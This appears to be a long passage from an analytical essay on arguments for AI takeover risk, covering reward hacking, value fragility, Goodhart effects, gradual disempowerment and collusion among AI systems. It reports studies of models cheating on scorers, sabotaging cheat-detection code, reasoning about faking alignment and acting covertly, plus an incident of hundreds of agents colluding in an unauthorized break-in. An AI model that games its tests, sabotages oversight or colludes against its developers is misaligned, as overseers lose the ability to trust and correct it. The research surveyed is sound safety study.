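In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the gap is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it sometimes changed how speed was measured instead. When METR described this kind of behaviour to o3 and asked whether it matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the cheating.

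Actual tampering is rarer. Bengio and his co-authors cite a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The model then tried to rewrite its own reward in well under 1% of trials, in a situation the researchers had constructed for the purpose.

A later Anthropic study bears most directly on Turner's argument. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other ways. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in around half of its responses. When asked to write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage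 that code 12% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training but told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in almost every case, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. Because the model generalized very differently despite the same rewards and the same cheats, reward alone did not determine what it came to pursue. Turner would expect this result, and it counts against the view that seeking reward is the one correct way to generalize. The first half of the study is still worrying, because it shows that ordinary training on flawed tests can produce sabotage that nobody rewarded.

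The break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier, took place outside any such experiment. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

That motive fits the reward premise better than simple cheating would. The agents took great risks to learn what would earn a good score on a test, although a good score may have brought them no reward. Bengio and his co-authors had predicted that trained agents would keep acting to get rewards even when none came. Turner's account can also explain the behaviour, because a system that only wants to complete its task still needs to know what counts as completing it. The behaviour isn't harmless under either explanation, but seeking information about the scorer falls short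 of seizing the reward mechanism and defending it forever.

### Support and scope

The reward premise has better support than the coherence premise. Companies train their systems on reward, and researchers have repeatedly caught those systems exploiting the way they are scored. The evidence for coherence is a theorem whose axioms a capable machine might not have to satisfy, a plausible pressure towards consistency, and one suggestive finding about language models. But the evidence for the reward premise is weaker for the behavior the argument most depends on. Reward hacking is common, reward tampering is rare, and nobody has observed a system plan a takeover to protect its reward.

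The coherence premise covers far more kinds of system than the reward premise. If the coherence argument worked, it would apply to an AI programmed by hand or copied from a human brain as much as to one trained on rewards. The reward premise covers only systems that reinforcement learning has shaped, that plan far ahead, and that have come to treat reward as their goal. Bengio and his co-authors need a separate argument for models that learn by imitating human text. They argue that in learning human language, such a model also picks up human aims, including the wish to survive and a willingness to deceive.

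A system built around reward need not be a pure reward maximizer. In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, Holtman (2021) compares the pure type to a company that cares only about profit. A law-abiding company has compliance officers who can block a profitable plan, and he describes an AI with the same structure. One program lists the possible actions, a second deletes the illegal ones, and a third picks the most profitable of those left. Companies already use designs like this for narrow decisions such as which advertisement to show. Extending them to a general agent is much harder, because someone would have to specify in advance everything the agent must not do.

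Under the narrower premise, developers could avoid reward maximization by changing how they train AI. Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would learn to explain observations and estimate probabilities and would have no goals to pursue in the world. On their account, a developer who trained only such systems would avoid the problem. Under the classical premise, changing the training method would give much less protection, because any sufficiently capable agent would become a maximizer however it was trained.

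## Value fragility narrowed to misspecified objectives

Whether an AI comes to maximize reward or something else, the danger depends on how bad the results are when a powerful system maximizes a nearly right objective. In the classical argument, a nearly right objective is almost as bad as a completely wrong one. The concerned scientists make the narrower claim that the objectives people write down or teach through feedback leave out part of what people want, and that strong optimization exploits the omission.

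### Yudkowsky's thesis

The classic statement of value fragility is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky imagined minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that values the feeling of discovery, but not actual discovery, would spend eternity enjoying that feeling without discovering anything. He conceded that not every such omission would ruin the future, but thought there was more than one that would.

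Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because its pointlessness is not a fact that intelligence could discover. He argued that most maximizers would explore only until they had a good option and would then mostly repeat it. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to build them that way. The argument relies on orthogonality, which allows a superintelligence to lack boredom, and on fragility, which implies that this one missing value would make the future nearly worthless.

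Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) made a related argument to AI researchers, that no simple goal would produce a good outcome. Complexity and fragility are different properties. A photograph is complex but survives a few wrong pixels, while a short password fails if one character is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks human values are both complex and fragile, so a small error in specifying them can ruin the outcome.

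*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. The claim depends on the optimization being extreme. Neighbours who disagree about how much novelty or honesty is worth can still live pleasantly on the same street, because neither can rebuild the world to suit a single preference.

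### Objectives that leave something out

The worry about imperfect objectives predates both sides of this debate. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine should be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. It will accept any change in the ignored variables for even a slight gain on the objective. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. For example, a delivery program that minimizes only travel time will drive as fast as the van can go. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched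 would turn to gold: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

This argument does not depend on a theory of human values. It would apply to a machine serving ants if the machine's objective left out something the ants cared about. Russell also qualified his claims with "often" and "may", whereas Yudkowsky wrote that a bad outcome was very probable.

Bengio and colleagues think designers cannot list every behaviour an AI should avoid, because a foolproof specification might have to spell out an exponentially large number of them. Lawyers face the same problem when they draft contracts. An AI with the apparently kind goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases, for example, might conclude that eliminating all life would reduce it to zero. Bengio and colleagues accept that people will have to settle for less than a guarantee, as they do in aviation, where regulators allow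 less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for AI.

Objective misspecification means training or instructing a system with an objective that does not capture what its designers want. A system can also go wrong when the objective is right. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game and rewarded it only when it did so. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one in every training case but in few others. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

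Better specification would not have helped the coin agent, because its objective was already specified correctly. More varied training cases would help, but developers cannot include every situation a general-purpose system will meet. Bengio and colleagues argue that either a misspecified objective or a misgeneralized goal is enough on its own to produce an AI that endangers humanity.

### A worked example

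Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's remark into a theorem. A small example built on their model shows the mechanism. Suppose people care about two things, a and b, and the true value of the world is

ln a + ln b

so that each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The two compete for resources, and a + b may not exceed 10. The AI's objective is a proxy, a stand-in for true value, and it counts only a. The world starts at a = b = 1, with most of the resources unused.

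| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Until a reaches 9, the AI uses spare resources and true value rises. After that, it can raise a only by taking resources from b. Raising a from 9 to 9.9 improves the proxy by 10% but erases the earlier gain in true value. As b approaches zero, true value falls without limit, but anyone watching only the proxy would still see steady improvement.

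Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can happen with any number of attributes. They assume that people want more of every attribute, that every attribute uses up some of a shared limit, and that the proxy rises with each attribute it mentions but leaves out at least one. The AI keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be. Name any level of true value, however low. The AI will eventually push the world to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

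1. For every level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns like those in the example, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.
2. Some attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary. If it fails, the AI could pursue some incomplete proxy forever while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

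The second condition shows how a crude protection can work. If a law or a physical limit kept b from falling below 0.5, the AI would stop at a = 9.5, where true value is 1.56, which is below its peak but far above its starting level.

Leaving something out of the objective also does much more damage than undervaluing it. Suppose the AI maximizes ln a + w ln b, where w is the weight on b and should be 1.

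| Weight on b | b at the end | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

An AI that gives b half its proper weight loses only about 4% of the best possible value, and one that gives b a tenth of that weight still does nearly as well as the AI that stopped at a = 9. This supports the argument in *On the fragility of values*, an essay on a rationalist forum, that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, even if the machine also pursues something else, and are fragile only while people are trying to define them. Yudkowsky's examples all leave out a value altogether.

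A reader of that essay added that things nobody aims for can still be abundant, as carbon dioxide is in the modern economy. If making more of attribute a required plenty of attribute b, the AI would preserve b. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that all attributes compete for the same limited resources. That assumption is reasonable for a world near its physical limits, but much less so for today's economy, where companies need healthy customers and staff.

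### What the narrower premise gives up

In the worked example, people can observe b. At a = 9 and b = 1, an extra unit of b is worth nine times as much as an extra unit of a. If people intervene then, they can give the AI a new objective that counts b, let it shift resources, and stop it at a = b = 5, the best state available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if people keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at that moment, an AI that wastes nothing will make the world better at each step until the most important attributes matter equally.

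Misspecification alone therefore predicts harm that people might notice and correct, while fragility predicts the loss of almost everything of value. Suppose the disease-fighting AI begins by closing hospitals so that doctors diagnose fewer cases. Under the narrower premise, the closures cause a scandal and the developers rewrite the objective. Scientists who argue from this premise to catastrophe must also explain why nobody rewrites the objective in time.

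The result about updating the proxy depends on the AI not changing the world faster than people can react and not preventing them from changing its objective. An intelligence explosion would break the first condition, and instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to break the second. Russell relies on something similar in a passage on the Future of Life Institute website, where he attributes the risk to the "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who set its objectives.

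Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want, a design that allows for correction from the start. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defends this design by arguing that people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports his view that trying to put "values" or "ethics" into a machine would be a dangerous folly. Yudkowsky reasoned that because human values are intricate, a goal system must inherit them in detail. Russell starts from the same difficulty but concludes that nobody should try to write a final list of those values.

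Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that correcting objectives after the fact may not be enough. They acknowledge that most reward hacking so far has been benign and that designers can usually patch an objective once they have spotted a fault. But they worry that there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance. They describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns its reward by preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and both measures look excellent until there is a catastrophic blackout.

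They prove a lower limit on how much designers would have to tell such an agent about what they want:

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. When circumstances vary a lot, p is tiny, so the designers must in effect supply a long list of acceptable alternatives. D is the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective, so it grows as arbitrary objectives lead to worse results.

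The limit depends heavily on D. Suppose acceptable performance scores 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits and the limit about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel, which is too low to deter anyone. Marklund and colleagues have in mind millions or billions of terabytes. A limit that large requires acceptable outcomes to be astronomically rare among all possible ones. Yudkowsky made much the same claim when he wrote that goals detached from human morality produce a universe full of paperclips. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues therefore assumes something close to fragility rather than replacing it.

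The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not help much. Both versions cover only an objective that people set once. They leave open whether continually updating the objective would avoid the problem, and whether the results apply to today's systems, which developers usually stop training early and then deploy without further learning.

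A small error can do serious damage in more ordinary ways. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a little reward for a useful step towards a goal. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 100 each time it reaches a goal, and getting there takes a hundred steps, for an average of 1 per step. Suppose the proxy also gives a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, for each step the AI spends holding the money it needs to get there. The AI then gets the most reward by holding the money forever and never reaching the goal.

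The scientists have therefore weakened the premise without abandoning it. Bengio and colleagues still argue that more capable systems amplify small errors in their goals, a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They illustrate this with a nail factory that had a quota for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, the factory made a few enormous ones. The story is probably untrue, but it shows why patching an objective can produce a new failure. It supports the narrower premise better than it supports value fragility, because somebody noticed the useless nails both times.

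### Whether language models already understand human values

Yudkowsky wrote *Value is Fragile* when no computer could hold a sensible conversation about ethics. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good about as sensibly as an ordinary person, without anyone having written human values out in code. He thought that if the difficulty was getting a description of human values into a computer, developers had gone a long way towards solving it.

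Both sides can cite texts in their defence. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) limits his claim about complexity to an AI that has to get things right "without further looking at humans". Language models don't meet that condition, because they are trained on a great deal of human writing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces a passage in which Russell anticipated this development, writing that the technology to model human preferences would presumably exist long before superintelligence. He added that companies would have strong reasons to use it, since one domestic robot that cooked the family cat could ruin the whole industry.

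Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values but not care about them. o3 showed the same pattern in METR's tests, cheating even though it could tell that users would not want it to.

This reply is right, but if a model already has a good concept of what people value, designers no longer need to describe those values from scratch. They only need to get the model to act on that concept. The difficulty then moves from misspecification to misgeneralization, which researchers can study with experiments.

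Using the concept as a target creates a further problem, however. Grace made the optimistic case in her 2022 essay, noting that image generators produce convincing human faces without leaving out a vital feature. But a generator produces a typical face, whereas a maximizer looks for whatever scores highest. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that image-recognition networks would score highly, and found patterns of static that a network identified as a lion with near certainty. Although the network recognized ordinary lions well, the search found images that its concept of a lion wrongly included.

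Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the same effect in language models in 2022. They built one scoring model to stand in for human judgement, trained a second to imitate its scores, and optimized answers to score well on the second. As optimization continued, the second model's scores kept rising, while the first model's rose and then fell, as true value does in the worked example. When the second model was trained on more data, optimization could go further before the first model's scores fell. A more accurate model of human judgement therefore helps, but how accurate it needs to be depends on how hard the system optimizes.

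### Hinton's proposal

Hinton wants AI to care about people, which bypasses the question of how to list what people want. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that trying to keep superintelligent systems submissive would fail because they would be smart enough to get around any restriction. He could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He therefore proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, though he said he did not know how to do this technically.

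The proposal uses instrumental convergence to people's advantage. Hinton argued that a caring AI would not want to lose its care for people, because it would not want them to die. If developers got the goal right once, the AI's tendency to protect its goals would help preserve it.

Developers would still have to define "care" correctly, though, and it is as hard to define as any other objective. Parents who love their children still overrule them, and a superintelligence with a parent's confidence might decide that adults need protection from their own choices. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. The comparison also assumes a way to produce care, which developers lack. Evolution took millions of years to produce maternal care, and some parents still neglect their children.

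Hinton's proposal is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Russell's, since it relies on the machine having the right goals instead of on people being able to correct it. But Hinton does not claim that the machine's care must match human values in every detail, and a mother does not need a complete theory of value to keep a baby alive and fairly happy.

### How well trained values hold in new situations

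Whether developers can give a system lasting care for people is partly an empirical question. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

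A small amount of training on a narrow task disturbed values that OpenAI had trained into the model. The model behaved badly across many subjects at once, which suggests that its values are linked. This does not look like Yudkowsky's picture, in which a mind loses one value and keeps the rest. If the values are linked, a developer might be less likely to omit boredom or honesty by accident, but one bad influence could damage many values together.

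Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to new situations. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported training two models to reason about a short set of rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert action, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

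Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. In Migliarini and colleagues' upgrade test, some models almost never favoured themselves and others usually did, so a model's impartiality in an unfamiliar case depends heavily on which developer trained it and how. In the Hugging Face break-in, which happened under real conditions, hundreds of agents did things their developer had not authorized.

How worrying a rate of 0.4% is depends on the premise. Under the narrower premise, it is a fault rate like those of other technologies, which developers can measure and reduce while their systems are still too weak to do irreversible harm. Under value fragility, the average matters much less than what the system would do if it could optimize without limit, and none of these experiments tests that.

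## Losing control without a decisive strategic advantage

An AI that optimizes a bad objective can do unlimited harm only if nobody stops it. In the classical argument nobody can, because the first superintelligence has a decisive strategic advantage. The concerned scientists usually leave this premise out and describe other ways people could lose control of AI systems, meaning the ability to correct, restrain or shut them down.

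### Why Bostrom needs the advantage

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might use a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, to form a singleton. An outline of his book *Superintelligence* defines a singleton as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. If that agency had a bad goal, no one else could stop it from bringing about a bad future. In a world with several powers, other governments, companies or AI systems could switch the misaligned system off, outbid it or fight it, and its goal would be one influence among many.

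An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it proposed putting the technology under international control. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the American side could easily outvote his own on the UN Security Council. Bostrom argued that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such a lead, including their attitude to risk, would not restrain an AI. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it, because a second fortune would be worth less to them than the first. An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally would accept any odds above 50%. This part of the argument assumes that the AI is a particular kind of expected-utility maximizer, so anyone who doubts that assumption has reason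 to doubt the conclusion too.

An AI could also cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, points out that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that killed most of humanity and wrecked its own computers in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

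### Power that people hand over

Bengio and colleagues' 2024 *Science* paper lists several ways an AI might scheme to gain power, then adds that an AI need not plot for influence "if it is freely handed over". As AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to use them widely and cut the number of people checking their decisions, or lose to rivals who do.

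An example with invented figures shows why good intentions may not help. Two competing firms use AI to make decisions, and each can keep or drop its human reviewers. The table gives one firm's profit.

| | Rival keeps reviewers | Rival drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps reviewers | 10 | 3 |
| Firm drops reviewers | 14 | 8 |

The firm earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop them and earn 8 each instead of 10, and nobody checks the AI's decisions. A government could fix this by fining firms 6 for dropping reviewers, which would make keeping them the better choice in both columns. When the competitors are countries, there is no higher government to impose the fine.

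The idea is older than the *Science* paper. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, at the expense of what they cannot, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. In 2023 Russell and the researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", in which companies automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. An automated mine might sell ore to an automated steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Once such a loop can run without human workers or customers, the companies in it have no commercial reason to protect people.

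The fullest version comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including David Krueger, who also signed the *Science* paper. Their *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, a share that has barely changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere.

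Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas an automated security force might not. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI companies to a rentier state, one that is funded by oil revenue and therefore depends less on its citizens and tends to answer to them less. The comparison is suggestive, but oil-rich Norway built its democracy before it found oil and still has a healthy one. Strong institutions may therefore survive even if the state loses the dependence on its citizens that helped create them.

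Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, spread and consume ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would not solve the problem by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds. Citizens would depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes, so they would have to rely on its goodwill.

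In this account, people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The argument therefore doesn't need orthogonality, instrumental convergence, reward seeking or a decisive strategic advantage. It assumes instead that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled early enough, people would keep the jobs AI could not do, and the bargaining power that comes with them. A late stall might not help much. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first but collapse before AI can do every task.

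Bostrom considered slow routes to disaster. In 2002 he described evolutionary pressures gradually eroding humanity's core values, and his 2014 book discusses a civilization that keeps growing after it has lost consciousness. But these were minor parts of his work, and his main argument in 2014 relied on a single system gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

### Many systems acting together

A group of AI systems could overpower people even if none of them could do it alone. In their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, Bengio and colleagues argue that if two systems can better achieve their goals by working together at people's expense, it is rational for them to collude, even if nobody programmed them to. AI systems might cooperate more easily than people do, because they can communicate quickly and might be able to inspect each other's internal workings. Several narrow systems could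 also combine different skills, such as hacking and persuasion.

Bengio and colleagues think collusion is most likely among copies of one system, or between a system and its improved successors, because these may share the same goals. Two copies of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible do share a goal, but if each copy wants to maximize its own reward, their goals differ, like those of two people who each want to be rich. Such copies could still make deals, but they would have to bargain and would risk betrayal. The reward premise, which the scientists use in place of coherence, therefore gives less reason to expect copies to collude than the classical paperclip maximizer would.

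The best evidence so far is the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents cooperated although they were supposed to work separately. Cooperation between copies is thus already a practical problem. However, the other 500 or so did not take part, so a common origin was not enough to make all the agents cooperate. Because all the agents came from one company, the incident also provides little evidence about whether systems from rival companies would collude.

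### Attacks that are cheaper than defences

Bengio and colleagues argue that well-behaved AI systems will not protect people from dangerous ones if some kinds of attack are much easier than defence. Their example is a lethal virus that an AI prepares in secret and then releases. Even with help from well-behaved AI systems, making and distributing a vaccine could take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

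Rival AI systems of similar strength are usually expected to make the world safer, because the others can contain any that turns hostile. That reasoning holds if defence is easier than attack. If attack is easier, each additional system is another source of danger. For example, if each system independently has a 1% chance of launching an attack that nobody can stop, the chance of at least one such attack is about 10% with 10 systems and about 63% with 100. A world with many similar systems could then be more dangerous than a world with one dominant system.

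This argument is strongest for biological weapons. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, although slow human organizations may hold defenders back. They also accept that progress in some fields could favour defence and make the world more stable.

An AI would also need a reason to attack. A self-preserving AI that relies on people for electricity and spare parts would destroy its own support by attacking them, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a rogue AI would depend on human industry until robots could replace it. Until then, it would do better to gain influence by persuasion, bribery or hacking. An early attack is more plausible if a person with murderous aims directs the AI, or if the AI doesn't care about its own survival.

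### Whether the advantage returns

An argument that doesn't start from a decisive strategic advantage may still rely on something like it later. Bengio and colleagues consider whether people and AI systems could agree to live together. They argue that agreements last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, as with two countries that could destroy each other with nuclear weapons, and are much less stable if one side finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty. They compare people to a native species facing an invasive one. A predator depends on its prey, but an invasive species doesn't need a native species that fills the same niche, and companies are designing AI to do the things people do.

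This argument assumes that superintelligent systems would be far stronger than people, but not that one of them would be stronger than all the others. The advantage can belong to three kinds of holder.

| Holder | How the advantage arises | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | It improves much faster than every rival | Rival systems of similar strength |
| AI systems collectively | People hand over work and decisions, or the systems cooperate | People keep the skills and positions that AI systems depend on |
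| People using AI | A state or small group controls the best systems | Rivals with similar systems, and staff who can refuse orders |

In Bostrom's account, a single system gains a decisive strategic advantage and people then lose control. In the handover argument, people lose control step by step, and AI systems collectively hold the advantage as a result. A critic therefore cannot refute the handover argument by showing that no AI will ever pull far ahead of its rivals.

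Chan and colleagues bring the premise back in a form closer to the original. They write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Fear of this could lead rivals to attack first. They make a weaker claim about other actors, which would include AI companies. Anyone with privileged or secret access to the best systems could threaten existing institutions, perhaps by using AI to persuade key decision-makers. Automating government work would also mean that fewer people had to cooperate for someone to seize power. In these cases, most people would lose power to other people, while the AI may obey its owners perfectly. This is a different danger from humanity losing control of AI.

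Rivals might stop any such lead from becoming decisive, but this protection is weakest during an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of technology could help, and cite an estimate that freely available models trail the best private ones by only four months. That lag is reassuring at today's pace, but if AI progress ran ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the present rate.

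Rivals that keep one another in check do not necessarily protect third parties. The late nineteenth-century European powers kept a rough balance among themselves while they divided up most of Africa. A balance between AI systems helps people only if some of the systems reliably work for people, or if people still have something the systems need.

### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind all of these routes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025), they describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish inventing new methods from building useful products and from changing how people and organizations work. They expect the last two to take decades, however fast the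 methods improve.

Much of their evidence concerns high-stakes decisions. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance prices, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Even where mistakes do little harm, people use AI less intensively than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

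On this view, organizations will not hand important decisions to systems they cannot trust, and regulators will intervene when some try. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time supervising AI. They also think automating a task makes it cheap, so people move on to work that machines cannot yet do. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

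*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Part of the disagreement is about a more basic question, whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Narayanan and Kapoor think it isn't, at least as people usually describe it, and they limit their account of human control to a world without it. They are mostly rejecting the first premise of the classical argument, so their account offers little reassurance to a reader who accepts that premise.

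Two developments since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote weaken part of their case. AI came to write most of Anthropic's code within 16 months, far faster than factories adopted electricity. This may not carry over to hospitals or courts, because software is unusually easy to test and AI companies are unusually keen users. The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious problem for their argument. They think AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, but those agents caused harm during a company's internal tests, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy does not slow AI companies' internal work.

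Their evidence is stronger against the handover argument, though it is better evidence that a handover would come late than that it won't come at all. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require a fast handover, and forty years of gradual change could still leave people powerless. Speed matters less than whether human supervision saves more than it costs. Dropping reviewers is profitable in the example above only because the AI's mistakes cost less than the reviewers do. For Epic's sepsis tool the reverse was true, and a hospital that trusted it blindly would have done worse than a cautious competitor. The pressure to drop reviewers begins when a system is so reliable that they rarely find a mistake. Supervision then looks like waste, and the reviewers get little practice at the rare cases where it matters.

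Kulveit and colleagues also answer the claim that people will always find new work. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and people moved to tasks that needed general intelligence. A machine that is better and cheaper at nearly all cognitive work would leave few such tasks. This reply is sound if AI reaches that level, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

### When people can no longer take power back

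Kulveit and colleagues describe the final loss of influence as effectively irreversible, but they list the thresholds beyond which people could not recover as an open question. This is a weakness in their argument, because people have often taken back power from those whose hold on it seemed secure, by breaking up monopolies, winning the vote or overthrowing governments. They reply that the old systems always needed human workers and soldiers, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that runs without people would not have these limits.

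One practical test of control is how long a society could manage without AI while it rebuilt its own abilities. Suppose a country lets AI run its hospitals, and training a doctor takes ten years. While the old doctors are still around, the country could switch back within months. Once they have retired, switching back would mean a decade of poor care. Skills may disappear even sooner, because students and employers stop investing in abilities they expect AI to replace. On this test, people lose control gradually, as switching back becomes more damaging until no government will do it, especially if rival countries keep their AI running.

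*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a less smooth path, in which many small disruptions weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. In that case, the losses might look reversible until the event.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several measures, including labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Labour's share has been stable for so long that a lasting fall would be easy to notice. But the fall could come late, since wages may rise before they collapse, and a booming economy could hide how little of it people still control.

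A threshold can exist even if nobody knows where it is. Fishing fleets have destroyed cod stocks although nobody could say beforehand how small a stock could get and still recover. Fisheries scientists can at least estimate how many fish are left and recommend a cautious quota, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how much influence people still have.

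## What joint statements and consensus reports assert

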